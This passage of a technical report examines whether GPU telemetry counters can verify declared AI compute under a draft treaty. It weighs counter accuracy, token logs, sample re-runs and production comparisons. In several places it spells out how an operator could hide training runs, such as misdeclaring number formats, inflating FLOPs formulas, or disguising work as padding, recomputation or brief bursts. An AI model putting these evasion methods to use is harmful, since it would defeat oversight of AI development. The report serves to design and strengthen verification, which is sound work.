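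Rahman and Tajdari found a similar overlap when they compared workloads by *arithmetic intensity*, the number of operations per byte of memory traffic. Of the 286 non-training configurations they ran on an H100 NVL, 101 fell within training's range. Image classifiers entered the range when the batch was large enough, and 32-bit prefill with GPT-2, an early language model, matched training almost exactly. The overlap should also occur in a modern data centre, because training and prefill both consist of large matrix multiplications, but the 35% share can't be carried over because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. In the 8-billion-parameter example, training performs about 1,200 operations per byte and prefill about 1,450, while decode for 32 users performs 32.

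A claim of so much prefill implies that other GPUs in the cluster are decoding. If the average prompt has 2,000 tokens, each prefill GPU reads about 12 prompts per second, most of which presumably need answers. With answers of 200 tokens, each prefill GPU creates a need for about 2,500 new tokens per second. A GPU that decodes for 32 users with prompts of that length generates about 3,500 tokens per second. There should therefore be about seven decode GPUs for every ten prefill GPUs, or fewer with larger batches, and the decode GPUs should show high DRAM activity and low tensor activity. If there are none, the operator needs to explain why. The reason may be innocent, since some services, such as those that index documents for search, read text without generating any.

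### The backward-pass argument

Rahman and Tajdari argue that training necessarily shows up in a GPU's energy use. They say the backward pass makes training three times as energy-intensive as inference for the same number of tokens. Someone who wants to hide training can move the energy use around or reduce it by training less, but can't eliminate it without also eliminating the weight updates the model needs to learn. Rahman and Tajdari also cite measurements from Microsoft's Azure data centres, where inference drew less power than training.

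This is correct for a fixed number of tokens, but none of the counters records tokens. Once the number format is known, tensor activity and clock speed give a rate of operations, which is the product of three quantities:

operations per second = *k* × parameters × tokens per second

Here *k* is 2 for a forward pass alone and 6 for training. In an hour, each GPU in the example performs 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, which could come from training on 30 million tokens or prefilling 89 million. Energy doesn't distinguish the two either, because prefill at three times the token rate of training does the same arithmetic and should draw about the same power. The Azure measurements are compatible with this if, as seems likely, ordinary inference there includes a lot of decode, which leaves the tensor cores mostly idle.

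The argument works again if the verifier has an independent count of the tokens served. If customers sent 24,700 prompt tokens per second to each GPU, prefill accounts for all the arithmetic, leaving none for training. If they sent 8,200, two-thirds of the arithmetic is unexplained, unless the model that served them was three times as large. The verifier therefore needs to know the model's size as well as the token count.

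The factor of three also varies with the kind of training. Some forms of fine-tuning, such as LoRA, freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones. This skips most of the gradient calculation for the frozen weights, so *k* is closer to 4. Recomputing all intermediate results raises *k* to 8. Training therefore takes two to four times as much computation per token as prefill, which is still a large difference if the token count is reliable.

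Operators who do both training and inference are harder to catch. In the first section's example, 10,000 GPUs needed only a tenth of a month for a run of 10²⁴ operations. If those GPUs served customers for the rest of the month at the same tensor activity, the token count would fall 10% short of what the counters imply. An error of two percentage points in an OFU of 40% is a relative error of 5%, so the verifier would notice a 10% shortfall, but without much margin.

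A run of 10²² operations takes those GPUs 42 minutes, which is 0.1% of the month and too little to be noticeable in a monthly total. Comparing the log with the counter readings minute by minute would work better, because if all the GPUs were training during those 42 minutes, the log would contain hardly any served tokens to account for the readings.

### Number formats

Because an H100's tensor cores work twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, a tensor activity of 0.40 at full clock speed means 396 trillion operations per second in BF16 but 791 trillion in FP8. Together with the ambiguity between training and prefill, this gives four explanations for the same reading on the same model, and their token rates differ by up to a factor of six:

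| Tokens per second at a tensor activity of 0.40 | BF16 | FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 8,200 | 16,500 |
| Prefill | 24,700 | 49,500 |

The format matters even if the operator admits to training. If the operator declares BF16 for a run that used FP8, the verifier will calculate half the true number of operations. A run of 10²⁴ operations, which the draft treaty described earlier would prohibit, would look like one of 5 × 10²³, which would need only approval and monitoring.

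The range is wider on newer chips. The GB200, from the generation after the H100, also supports a 4-bit format called NVFP4, with a theoretical peak four times that of BF16. Pedersen and colleagues describe a training run on 6,144 GB200s that normally used a mix of BF16, FP8 and NVFP4, but that engineers switched to BF16 alone for several periods of debugging. During those periods, each GPU's rate of operations stayed about the same, but OFU rose because BF16 needs more tensor core cycles for the same arithmetic. The higher OFU correctly showed that the hardware was busier, but a verifier who wants to know how much computation took place needs to find out the format separately.

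Separate tensor counters for each format, such as those in the Kempner Institute's list, would remove most of the ambiguity on GPUs that support them. NVML's counter-based interface, GPM, is less helpful. According to Wassermann and colleagues, it reports tensor activity for integer, double-precision and half-precision work and for all formats combined, but not for FP8 separately. A combined figure well above the sum of the other three might point to FP8, but a verifier would first have to confirm this by running known workloads.

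### Phases too short to show

Wassermann and colleagues explain that GPM users can't retrieve the raw counter values and have to leave at least 100 milliseconds between samples. Because the values are averaged over each interval, the verifier learns that the cycles of a short burst occurred during the interval, but not when.

This loss is most serious for the optimizer update, which has no counterpart in inference. The 11-millisecond update in the earlier example takes up about 1% of a one-second reading. If DRAM activity is 0.8 during the update and 0.1 the rest of the time, the reading rises from 0.100 to 0.108. The verifier's prediction for DRAM activity could be wrong by a factor of two or three, so the verifier cannot tell from an increase of 0.008 whether an update took place.

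Repetition helps a little. Each training step in the example lasts about two seconds and contains one update, so the increase should appear in about every second reading. But two seconds is the shortest cycle that one reading per second can represent. Shorter cycles average out or show up as slower fluctuations that don't match the length of any training step.

### More from the same counters

NVIDIA advises users to compare several metrics over a representative interval and check them against the application's throughput, rather than draw conclusions from one high reading. This applies to a verifier too, but the number of counters matters less than whether the competing explanations predict different values for them. SM activity, occupancy, tensor activity and DRAM activity can all be nearly the same for training and prefill. NVLink traffic depends on how the GPUs divide the work, so it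 can add information that the other four lack.

NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* lists NVLink counters for the bytes sent and received over each link, as well as the total for the GPU. Where links connect GPUs directly, the per-link counters show which GPUs exchanged data, and the verifier can compare the pattern with the declared arrangement. They reveal less in machines where every link leads to a central switch, because a link's byte count then doesn't show which GPU the data came from or went to.

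Faster sampling would make the optimizer update easier to see. DCGM can take readings every 100 milliseconds instead of every second, and the update would then fill 11% of a reading. In one of every 20 readings, DRAM activity would rise from 0.10 to about 0.18 and tensor activity would fall from 0.40 to about 0.36. If the update straddled two readings, each would show part of the change.

An inference service also produces jumps in DRAM activity as prompts arrive and answers finish, so a single jump proves nothing. A jump that recurs at the same interval for hours would be unusual. Rahman and Tajdari sampled about once a second and left other rates to future work. They also didn't test services that handle many users at once, which are the honest workloads a verifier would meet most often. The practical benefit of faster sampling is therefore still unclear.

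### Token logs

The most useful addition would be a log of requests, with the time of each one and the number of tokens in the prompt and the answer. Demand usually varies over the day, so a verifier could plot the GPUs' operations per second against the logged tokens per second and fit a straight line. If the GPUs do nothing but prefill with the 8-billion-parameter model, the line should pass through zero with a slope of 16 billion operations per token. A slope well above that would mean that the work per token is greater than the operator claims. If the line doesn't pass through zero, the GPUs are doing work unrelated to the requests.

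Even in an honest service, GPU work doesn't always rise in a straight line with the number of tokens logged. Many services store the keys and values of recurring prompts, such as a long set of instructions at the start of every conversation, instead of recalculating them. The log then contains more tokens than the GPUs processed, so it needs to record which ones came from storage.

The bigger problem is that the log is also a software record. If the operator writes it, the operator can forge it as easily as the trace, choosing token counts that fit the counter readings. The log becomes independent evidence only if the operator can't write it alone. For example, the verifier could run the gateway through which requests enter the data centre, or compare a sample of the log with customers' own records.

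### Network records

Network records give a rough upper limit on how many tokens came from outside the data centre. A token of text is about four bytes, so 24,700 tokens per second is about 100 kB/s per GPU, or 1 GB/s for 10,000 GPUs. If much less than that arrived, most of the claimed prompts can't have come from customers. More traffic than that proves little, because the bytes could be anything.

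These records have to come from network equipment or other software. In *Field Identifiers*, the fields for ConnectX, NVIDIA's line of network adapters, cover health, errors, temperature and the connection to the host, but not the number of bytes sent over the network.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the network as well as recording it. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another, but their connection to everything else is only fast enough for the tokens of a text service and too slow for the gradients that training has to exchange. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 128 GPUs doing prefill need about 13 MB/s for prompts. As part of a larger training run of the usual kind, the same GPUs would have to send at least 16 GB of gradients per two-second step, or 8 GB/s. Scher and Thiergart think such a limit is feasible with minor changes to existing technology and without access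 to the operator's code, although inspectors would need physical access.

The limit doesn't stop the 128 chips from training a model by themselves. At 40% of their BF16 peak, they would reach 10²² operations in a little over two days but need about 228 days to reach 10²⁴, or half that time in FP8. A verifier who enforced such a limit could therefore tolerate much more uncertainty about any one group's readings. Scher and Thiergart also warn that advances in distributed training make verification harder, and methods that exchange gradients less often would weaken this limit.

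### Re-running a sample

A verifier can also test the log directly by rerunning some of the declared work, as Scher and Thiergart propose. The verifier picks requests at random, runs them through the declared model and compares the results with the recorded ones. The comparison needs some tolerance, because GPUs can produce slightly different results when they add numbers in a different order.

Suppose a fraction *f* of the claimed computation is false and each re-run of a false entry exposes it. If the verifier picks entries in proportion to the computation they claim, the chance of missing all the false ones in *n* draws is

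(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a tenth of the computation is false, 44 random draws bring the chance of missing it below 1%. If only 0.1% is false, as with the 42-minute run, that takes about 4,600 draws. For prompts of 2,000 tokens, one H100 could redo the prefill for all 4,600 in about six minutes.

The verifier doesn't need to know who sent the requests, because an operator who invents prompts and runs them still uses up computing time that training would have needed. The prompts must differ from one another, since a service can answer a repeated prompt from stored keys and values with little computation. A correct result shows only that some GPU did the work, so the check also depends on there being no undeclared GPUs.

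The main difficulty with re-running is that the verifier needs the model's weights and the customers' prompts, both of which the operator will want to keep secret. Scher and Thiergart propose doing the re-runs in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak sensitive information, but they call the need for such infrastructure "a tall order".

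## Laboratory tests of counter accuracy

Before accusing an operator of forging a trace, a verifier has to know how much a genuine trace and a working counter can differ. The most direct way to find out is to run a computation of known size on a GPU and compare the counter reading with the calculated value. NVIDIA engineers have done this in detail for tensor activity, but there is much less evidence for the other counters.

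### Known matrix multiplications

Pedersen and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, ran 500 matrix multiplications of random size in each of three number formats on the H100 and four on the GB200. The dimensions M, N and K were random multiples of 16, or of 128 for NVFP4. Each multiplication ran repeatedly for five minutes while Nsight Systems read the tensor counter and the clock speed 10,000 times per second. They combined these readings into OFU, the utilization estimate, and compared it with the true utilization, which they calculated by timing the multiplications and counting 2MNK operations for each.

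They also ran each multiplication once under Nsight Compute, which counts the operations the hardware performed, including padding. They then multiplied OFU by the ratio of necessary to performed operations to get a corrected estimate. In the table, FP16 is a 16-bit format as fast as BF16, and TF32 is a shortened 32-bit format that runs at half that speed. Errors are in percentage points of utilization.

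| GPU and format | Mean error, uncorrected | Mean error, corrected | Within 2 points, uncorrected | Within 2 points, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.90 | 0.06 | 64% | 100% |
| H100, TF32 | 3.46 | 0.50 | 44% | 99% |
| H100, FP8 | 1.58 | 0.07 | 73% | 100% |
| GB200, FP16 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 86% | 100% |
| GB200, TF32 | 2.10 | 1.03 | 65% | 100% |
| GB200, FP8 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 96% | 100% |
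| GB200, NVFP4 | 1.21 | 1.15 | 87% | 95% |

On the H100, padding accounts for almost all of the error in FP16 and FP8, leaving less than a tenth of a point. On the GB200, correcting for padding hardly helps, and it makes FP8 slightly worse. The corrected GB200 estimates are consistently about 1 point too low, which Pedersen and colleagues think is probably a side effect of reading the counters so often. Repeating the multiplications while reading the counters less often would show whether they are right.

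Pedersen and colleagues summarize the corrected error as at most 2 points in every configuration, but their figures include exceptions. About 25 of the 500 NVFP4 multiplications had errors above 2 points, and about 1% of the TF32 multiplications on the H100 had errors above 5 points.

In a separate GB200 test with large matrices, the speedups over TF32 calculated from OFU were 1.85 times for BF16, 3.51 for FP8 and 6.75 for NVFP4. The measured speedups were 1.78, 3.27 and 6.10, so OFU overstated them by 4%, 7% and 11%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the table because each ratio includes the errors of two formats, but a verifier should allow a larger margin of error when a trace reports very low precision.

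### Padding and the choice of kernel

To calculate the padding, a verifier rounds up twice, first to whole tiles and then to whole clusters. If ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to the next whole number, the number of rows that the GPU computes is

padded rows = ⌈⌈M ÷ tile height⌉ ÷ cluster height⌉ × cluster height × tile height

with cluster height counted in tiles. The same formula gives the padded columns from N.

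Suppose M, N and K are all 4,352, and the kernel uses 256 × 160 tiles in clusters two tiles high and one wide. The rows fill 17 tiles, but each cluster is two tiles high, so the GPU computes 18 tiles, or 4,608 rows. The columns fill 27.2 tiles, so the GPU computes 28, or 4,480 columns. If K needs no padding, the GPU performs 4,608 × 4,480 ÷ 4,352² = 1.09 times the necessary operations. At a true utilization of 55%, OFU would be 60%.

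Pedersen and colleagues profiled square matrices of every size from 128 to 16,384 in steps of 128, and about 1,000 more with random sizes. From 4,096 upwards, padding added 2–3% on average and at most about 9% when the size was a multiple of 128. For random sizes, it added about 5% on average and at most about 12%.

The amount of padding also depends on which kernel NVIDIA's cuBLAS library selects. On the GB200, cuBLAS used nvJet kernels for FP16, FP8 and NVFP4, and padding levelled off at 2–4%. For TF32 it used XMMA and CUTLASS kernels, whose padding was as high as 33% for small matrices and fell more slowly as the matrices grew. This probably explains why TF32 has the largest uncorrected errors in the table.

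cuBLAS bases its choice on the shape of the matrices, the format, the GPU and its clock speeds, among other things. The same line of PyTorch code can therefore launch different kernels on different machines. A verifier who has only the declared matrix sizes, and not the kernel names, is stuck with something like the uncorrected errors.

### Errors in the clock speed

The clock speed is read at one instant, so a single reading can be far from the average. During a sustained 16,384-wide multiplication on an H100, the clock ranged from about 1,201 to 1,558 MHz, with a mean of 1,352 MHz and a standard deviation of 32 MHz. If the verifier read the clock at one of these extremes, it would calculate an OFU of 0.60 or 0.78 instead of 0.68.

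Averaging solves most of this. Pedersen and colleagues measured utilization on a GB200 once per second for 3,000 seconds, then discarded readings to imitate slower collection. Utilization was about 55%, and the 95% confidence interval was at most ±0.07 percentage points with one reading every 5 seconds and ±0.22 with one every 30 seconds.

Those intervals apply to a 50-minute window. For a single reading, the H100's standard deviation of 32 MHz amounts to about 1.6 points of OFU. If successive errors are independent, averaging two readings over a minute gives a margin of about ±2.2 points, and averaging 60 gives about ±0.4. A verifier comparing a trace with the counters minute by minute should therefore collect the clock speed every second.

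A wrong maximum clock speed causes an error that averaging doesn't remove. If a verifier uses the H100's SM limit instead of its tensor-core limit, a job at 40% of the BF16 peak appears to run at 37%. NVIDIA hasn't published a separate tensor-core limit for the GB200, so Pedersen and colleagues used its SM limit of 2,062 MHz. With 148 SMs and 8,192 operations per SM per cycle, that limit gives 2,500 trillion operations per second, which matches the published peak.

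### Arithmetic outside the tensor cores

Matrix multiplications hardly use the GPU's general-purpose units, so they can't test how much OFU misses by ignoring those units. The omission is tiny for an ordinary transformer, but an operator could deliberately train on the general-purpose units. An H100's 132 SMs can each perform 256 32-bit operations per cycle outside the tensor cores, or 67 trillion per second for the chip at 1,980 MHz, which is 7% of the BF16 tensor peak. At 40% of that non-tensor rate, 10,000 GPUs would need about ten hours to perform 10²² operations, with a tensor activity of zero.

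The work would still show up in the DCGM field for the activity of the 32-bit units, which NVIDIA documents. A verifier who collects that field alongside tensor activity closes this gap.

### How operators normally collect counters

Pedersen and colleagues used a developer tool to take their 10,000 readings per second. DCGM reads counters once per second by default and at most once every 100 milliseconds, and data centres often read them less frequently. NVIDIA's *Collecting GPU Telemetry* gives a default interval of 30 seconds for DCGM Exporter, a program that passes DCGM's readings to monitoring databases. The guide shortens this to 33 milliseconds for benchmarking, but the counter-based values presumably can't refresh faster than DCGM's 100-millisecond minimum.

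Administrators of Perlmutter, a supercomputer with A100 GPUs at a US national laboratory, have set DCGM to sample every 10 seconds, and users can't change the rate. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) uses only counters that Perlmutter's staff have validated, because hardware counters can be noisy.

Slow collection shouldn't bias the average of tensor activity as long as the readings are no more than 30 seconds apart, the longest window over which DCGM averages. At longer intervals, according to Pedersen and colleagues, the result is an average of averages and the errors compound. A verifier should therefore accept intervals of at most 30 seconds, which is DCGM Exporter's default.

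Some GPUs can't measure every field at once. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the T4, an older inference chip, can measure SM activity, occupancy, tensor activity, 32-bit activity, and DRAM, PCIe and NVLink traffic together. 16-bit and 64-bit activity outside the tensor cores need separate passes. If a user also requests one of these, DCGM has to *multiplex*, alternating between the conflicting fields as it does on the V100, which gives only an estimate of each.

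The estimate should be close for a steady workload, but it could be wrong for one that varies in a regular cycle. If a job alternates between one second of tensor activity at 0.8 and one second at zero, and DCGM switches fields at the same pace, DCGM could report 0.8 or zero when the true average is 0.4. Verifiers can avoid this by using DCGM to list which fields can be collected together on each type of GPU, and collecting only compatible fields.

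### Testing the measurement with a known load

A verifier can check the laboratory results with dcgmproftester, a program NVIDIA ships with DCGM. It generates a controlled load for a chosen field and, according to NVIDIA's *Command Line*, can compare the activity it produces with what DCGM measures.

In the A100 example in NVIDIA's documentation, the automatic comparison is off, but the output still allows a rough check. The program generated about 253 trillion operations per second, or 81% of the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion, while DCGM showed a tensor activity of about 0.93. These two results agree if the clock ran at 87% of its maximum, or about 1,230 MHz. That is plausible for such a heavy load, but the example doesn't include a clock reading, so a repeat of the test would need to record one.

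Another example uses an A100 divided between two users, with 42 SMs each. DCGM reported a tensor activity of 0.952 for each part but 0.816 for the whole GPU. In this mode only 98 of the chip's 108 SMs are available, so the whole-GPU figure is 0.952 × 84 ÷ 98 = 0.816. A verifier who divided by 108 would expect 0.74 and wrongly suspect hidden work.

These tests all rely on NVIDIA, which makes the chip, the counter, the software that reads the counter and the test workload. A verifier can reduce this dependence by writing a separate workload, supplying random matrices and checking the products. The workload should also include pauses, because at full load the clock never drops to its idle speed and the test would miss the errors that idle time causes.

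### NVML's GPM interface

Wassermann and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University focused their tests mainly on idle time. They checked GPM after noticing that SM utilization sometimes exceeded GPU utilization, which would be impossible if both were shares of time. The cause was the difference between cycles and time described earlier.

They illustrate their correction with an interval in which kernels ran for 60% of the time and GPM reported an SM utilization of 0.30. Dividing 0.30 by 0.60 suggests that the SMs were 50% utilized while kernels ran. But the GPU spent a fifth of the interval at low idle speeds, so its average clock was about 1,635 MHz, compared with 1,850 MHz while kernels were running. The corrected figure is

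(0.30 × 1,635) ÷ (0.60 × 1,850) = 0.44

This correction brought GPM's readings close to Nsight Compute's. The test programs included a quantum chemistry package and a standard supercomputer benchmark. Wassermann and colleagues repeated most of the programs until each job had lasted at least two hours. They consider one reading a minute good enough for jobs of at least two hours that are idle no more than 20% of the time. Tensor utilization seems to depend on the clock too, but they compared only SM utilization and occupancy with Nsight Compute.

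In the tests, GPM didn't interfere with DCGM or NVIDIA's developer tools, so a verifier could use it as a second source of readings without interrupting the first. However, GPM values read through nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line tool, arrived one interval late. With readings every 90 seconds, PCIe traffic that should have appeared at 17:19:36 appeared at 17:21:07. A verifier who didn't know about the delay would match each reading to the wrong part of the trace.

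### Memory, SM and NVLink counters

*Measuring GPU Memory Traffic on the NVIDIA GB10 Without C2C Telemetry* (Panigrahy, Kota and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an independent test of DRAM readings. The GB10 is a desktop system whose GPU has no memory of its own and shares the main processor's. All the GPU's memory traffic passes through the L2 cache, which has its own counters. Panigrahy and colleagues copied, read and wrote known volumes of 2 or 4 GiB and compared them with the counter readings. The readings were within 0.005% of the true volume on one machine and within 0.28% on another, where the error was larger because a running desktop environment also used memory.

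They also measured an unmodified server running Mistral 7B, a language model with 13.5 GiB of weights. For a prompt of 1,510 tokens, the weights in use and the cached keys and values add up to 13.45 GiB for each new token, and the counters recorded 13.47 GiB. A verifier would make the same calculation for a decode trace. It was accurate to about 0.2% in this test, which ran only one request at a time.

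Memory traffic during prefill was harder to predict. The GPU read the weights about 2.9 times for the one prompt, probably because the server processed it in chunks. A verifier who assumed a single pass would have underestimated the traffic by almost two-thirds.

In the GB10 tests, the counters also recorded 15.2% more writes than expected to pageable memory, which the operating system can move. Panigrahy and colleagues don't know whether the GPU really moved the extra data, and they advise comparing only workloads that allocate memory in the same way.

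In *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested SM activity counters on the H20, a GPU of the H100's generation. They wrote a kernel that kept different SMs busy for different lengths of time and recorded the cycles with each SM's own clock. The counters differed from these records by at most 0.2%. When another kernel read from only one slice of the L2 cache, at least 99.99% of the counted traffic was on that slice. The researchers could check the counters for individual DRAM channels only against totals from NVIDIA's own software, which shows that they decoded the values correctly but not that the counts are right.

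The hardware counts events separately for every SM, but the software merges the counts before reporting them. To get the separate counts, Wang and colleagues had to work out the undocumented format in which NVIDIA's profiling library stores them. In one attention kernel, these counts showed that 50 of the H20's 78 SMs were executing about twice as many instructions as the other 28. A verifier with access to such counts would have far more than eight readings per second to compare with a trace.

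Both studies read the counters through CUPTI rather than DCGM, whose profiling functions don't load on the GB10. No published test seems to check DCGM's DRAM activity or NVLink bytes against known transfers, and the only check on occupancy is the Aachen comparison between two NVIDIA tools. Copying a known number of bytes between two GPUs would be an easy way to test the NVLink counters.

### From error to tolerance

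If a verifier accepts any trace whose predicted OFU is within 2 percentage points of the reading, a trace for a job at 40% utilization could misstate up to 5% of the computation and still pass. That is a lot of computation in a large data centre, and the table shows how much an operator could hide on 10,000 H100s in a 730-hour month.

| Accepted gap | Share of a job at 40% | Hidden operations, BF16 | Hidden operations, FP8 |
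|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12.5% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 points | 5% | 5.2 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 0.06 points | 0.15% | 1.6 × 10²² | 3.1 × 10²² |

On the H100, 96% of the uncorrected FP16 errors are within 5 points, and all the corrected ones are within 2 points. With a 2-point tolerance, hidden work in FP8 could reach 10²⁴ operations, the level the draft treaty prohibits. Even if the verifier could reduce the tolerance to 0.06 points, the mean corrected error, hidden work could still exceed 10²² operations, the level at which the treaty requires approval.

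Averaging over a longer period reduces random errors such as clock noise, but it doesn't remove the error from padding, which always raises OFU above the true utilization. An operator can therefore pass off a few points of hidden training as padding unless the verifier calculates the padding for each kernel.

The operator also has to spread the hidden work thinly. If five percent of the GPUs trained full time, they would stand out in a comparison of individual GPUs. If all the GPUs trained for a day and a half, the training would stand out in an hourly comparison. If the verifier compares every GPU every minute, each one can train for only about three seconds per minute, which is one or two steps of the 8-billion-parameter run described earlier. This is possible, but the operator would have to keep both the training run and the inference model in memory, or keep swapping them.

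## Software claims compared with counters on production clusters

A real training job is harder to check than a test multiplication because nobody knows exactly how many operations it performs. It runs many kinds of kernel and pauses to save its progress, and its software estimates utilization from a formula. Pedersen and colleagues compared these estimates with counter readings for 608 training jobs, which seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing the cross-check on production machines.

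The work grew out of an efficiency review of several large GPU clusters inside NVIDIA. Training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks, well below the healthy range of 35–50%, but only about a fifth of the workloads reported MFU. The counters covered every job, including those without added code to report MFU.

### The 608 jobs

The jobs ran on H100s between 27 August and 10 September 2025 and used between 8 and 5,888 GPUs each. They came from 26 users in an internal research group and covered 80 configurations. All the jobs used Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for training large models, which estimates how many operations a job performs from the model's architecture. The researchers divided this estimate by the running time and the H100's BF16 peak to get the claimed MFU. They calculated OFU from DCGM readings taken every 30 seconds and averaged it over all of a job's GPUs.

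Claimed MFU averaged 25.1% and OFU averaged 25.0%, but the averages were close only because claims that were too high offset claims that were too low. For a single job, the two figures differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, about a quarter of the typical claim. They were within 10 points of each other for 79.4% of jobs and more than 20 points apart for 6.7%. A verifier who compared only the cluster-wide averages would have found almost no discrepancy.

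The correlation between the two figures was 0.53, where 1 means they rise and fall exactly in step. It increased to 0.78 when Pedersen and colleagues left out 82 jobs with known errors in the operation count. They give 0.78 in their summary, but 0.53 is a better guide to what a verifier would see before anyone has found the errors. Correlation is also a weak test of honesty, because it would be 1 even if every claim were exactly half the counter reading.

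The gaps varied a lot with job size. The last column of this table shows the average gap divided by the average claim.

| GPUs | Jobs | Claimed MFU | Gap in points | Gap as share of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 28.7% | 7.5 | 26% |
| 16 | 48 | 23.8% | 12.2 | 51% |
| 64 | 52 | 23.6% | 2.2 | 9% |
| 128 | 48 | 24.3% | 4.5 | 19% |
| 256 | 76 | 20.1% | 9.1 | 45% |
| 288 | 65 | 40.1% | 18.0 | 45% |
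| 512 | 144 | 23.9% | 3.6 | 15% |
| 736 | 11 | 24.2% | 3.6 | 15% |
| 768 | 57 | 16.9% | 1.2 | 7% |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0% | 4.1 | 12% |
| 1,536 | 10 | 12.4% | 0.3 | 2% |
| 2,944 | 33 | 24.0% | 2.6 | 11% |
| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6% | 1.5 | 11% |

The average gap was 2.4 points for the 158 jobs with 768 or more GPUs. That is encouraging, because the training runs an agreement would restrict need many GPUs. But the gap was still around a tenth of the claimed value in most of these groups.

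Job size may not be the cause of the differences. The 64-GPU jobs agreed better than the 1,024-GPU jobs, and some groups probably consist of a few models that the same people trained repeatedly. Among the 736-GPU jobs, the gap had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, which suggests that much of the error comes from the model and its formula rather than random noise.

If so, a verifier could measure the usual gap for a configuration once and then look for changes, an approach similar to the baseline Scher and Thiergart propose. The baseline would have to come from a supervised run, because otherwise the operator could include hidden work in it.

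Pedersen and colleagues don't explain the 12.2-point gap for 16-GPU jobs or say whether the claims or the counter readings were higher. If the claims were too high, they were about twice the counter readings (23.8% against 11.6%). A job that used FP8 would explain the doubling, because the researchers divided every job's operations by the BF16 peak. If the claims were too low, full recomputation of intermediate results could account for about 8 of the 12 points. Both explanations are guesses, but the jobs were honest and the gap was still about half the claimed figure.

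### Formulas that overstated the work

When Pedersen and colleagues examined the largest gaps, they found two errors in how Megatron-LM counted operations. One affected a 16-billion-parameter *mixture-of-experts* model running on 288 GPUs. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks ("experts") and sends each token to only a few of them. The job's claimed MFU of 54.27% made it look like one of the most efficient in the fleet, but its OFU was 25.58%.

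This model shrank each token's data from 2,048 numbers to 512 before passing it to the experts. Megatron-LM's formula counted operations as if the experts worked on all 2,048, which inflated the total about threefold. Correcting the count lowered the claimed figure to 18.45%.

The corrected claim was 7 points below the counter reading, and Pedersen and colleagues don't explain the gap, which is more than a quarter of the measured tensor work. Full recomputation would raise the claim from 18.45% to 24.6%, and padding could easily account for the last point, but they don't say whether the job used recomputation. An operator hiding training would also produce this kind of gap.

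The other error affected an 8-billion-parameter hybrid model. Some of its layers used attention, some were ordinary or mixture-of-experts networks, and some used Mamba, an alternative to attention that keeps a running summary of the text. Megatron-LM counted every layer as attention plus an ordinary network and reported 24.51%, while OFU was 15.56%. After engineers corrected the formula, the software reported 17.8–18.0% for later runs of a similar model, and OFU was 18.5–18.7%.

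Mistakes like these are likely to recur as model designs change. In the bug report *Inaccurate FLOPs Calculation for Models with Specialized Attention*, the GitHub user NuojCheng points out that Megatron-LM's FLOPs formula assumes each token attends to all earlier ones, so it overestimates the computation in models that attend only to nearby text. The error grows with the length of the text.

One branch of NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.utils.flops_formulas*, from another of its training tools, assumes that half of a model's layers are mixture-of-experts layers and labels this a "simplified assumption". Some formulas have improved. For example, NVIDIA's *flops_utils* documents separate counts for Mamba layers and for experts that work on shrunken data.

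An operator can hide work by overstating the computation in its declared workload, even though overstatement might seem harmless under a compute limit. In the hybrid job, the formula could account for 24.51% utilization, but the job used only 15.56%. The operator could have added about 9 percentage points of hidden training, and the total would still have matched the claim. An inflated formula for inference could hide training in the same way, so the verifier has to check the formula as well as its result.

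### Recomputed work

Unlike in the first two cases, the software figure in the third was lower than the counter figure. An 8-billion-parameter model that generates images and videos ran on 256 GB200s, separately from the 608 jobs. The software reported an MFU of 26%, but OFU was 34%. The job recomputed its intermediate results, and the MFU formula left out this repeated work. Including it raised MFU to 33%.

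Of the three known miscounts, this is the only one that understated what the hardware did, and understating is the dangerous error if a limit applies to all computation. Whether it was a mistake depends on the definition of MFU. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, distinguishes MFU from *hardware FLOPs utilization*, which also includes recomputation, in its customer guide *Measuring MFU and job performance*. By that distinction, 26% was a correct MFU. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also leaves recomputation out of its MFU figures.

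Regulators also have to define which computation counts. Some of developers' duties under the EU's AI Act depend on how much computation went into training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to leave out recomputation done to save memory and to give estimates with an error margin of 30%.

Under that rule, the counters for the image and video model would overstate its training compute by about 31%. With a limit of 10²⁴ operations, a legal run of 8 × 10²³ could appear to exceed it. The verifier would have to subtract the recomputed work, which a dishonest operator could exploit. With full recomputation, a quarter of the measured work is repetition, so an operator could claim to recompute everything, recompute nothing, and use that quarter for something else.

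A forged kernel trace could list repeated kernels that never ran, so any allowance for recomputation needs separate evidence. For example, a sample of training steps could be rerun while the verifier monitors the job's memory use.

### A month on 6,144 GPUs

The training run on 6,144 GB200s that sometimes switched to BF16 alone gave Pedersen and colleagues a longer comparison, covering 711 hours, or about 30 days. The model was a mixture-of-experts hybrid of Mamba and transformer layers. To calculate MFU for its usual mix of number formats, they used an effective peak rate:

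effective peak = total operations ÷ sum of (operations in each format ÷ peak rate for that format)

If half the operations were in BF16, at 2,500 trillion per second, and half in NVFP4, at 10,000 trillion, the effective peak would be 4,000 trillion. The effective peak therefore depends on the share of work the software reports in each format, and an operator could misstate that share.

The correlation between MFU and OFU was 0.718 point by point and 0.977 between job averages. The run consisted of 174 jobs, which lasted about four hours on average. Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference between the correlations to noise in the clock readings and to short-lived phases of the work. Some of the high correlation may come from the BF16-only periods, which raised both figures together.

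This result is a problem for a verifier who wants to catch short bursts of hidden training, because the two records agree least over short intervals. Averages over several hours are more reliable, but an operator could hide more training in them.

The two figures agreed to within 1 percentage point on average in both the mixed-format and the BF16-only periods, which is closer than in most of the H100 groups. But 1 percentage point is a lot of computation on a cluster this large. Over 711 hours, 1% of the BF16 peak of 6,144 GB200s is 3.9 × 10²³ operations, 39 times the level at which the draft treaty would require approval.

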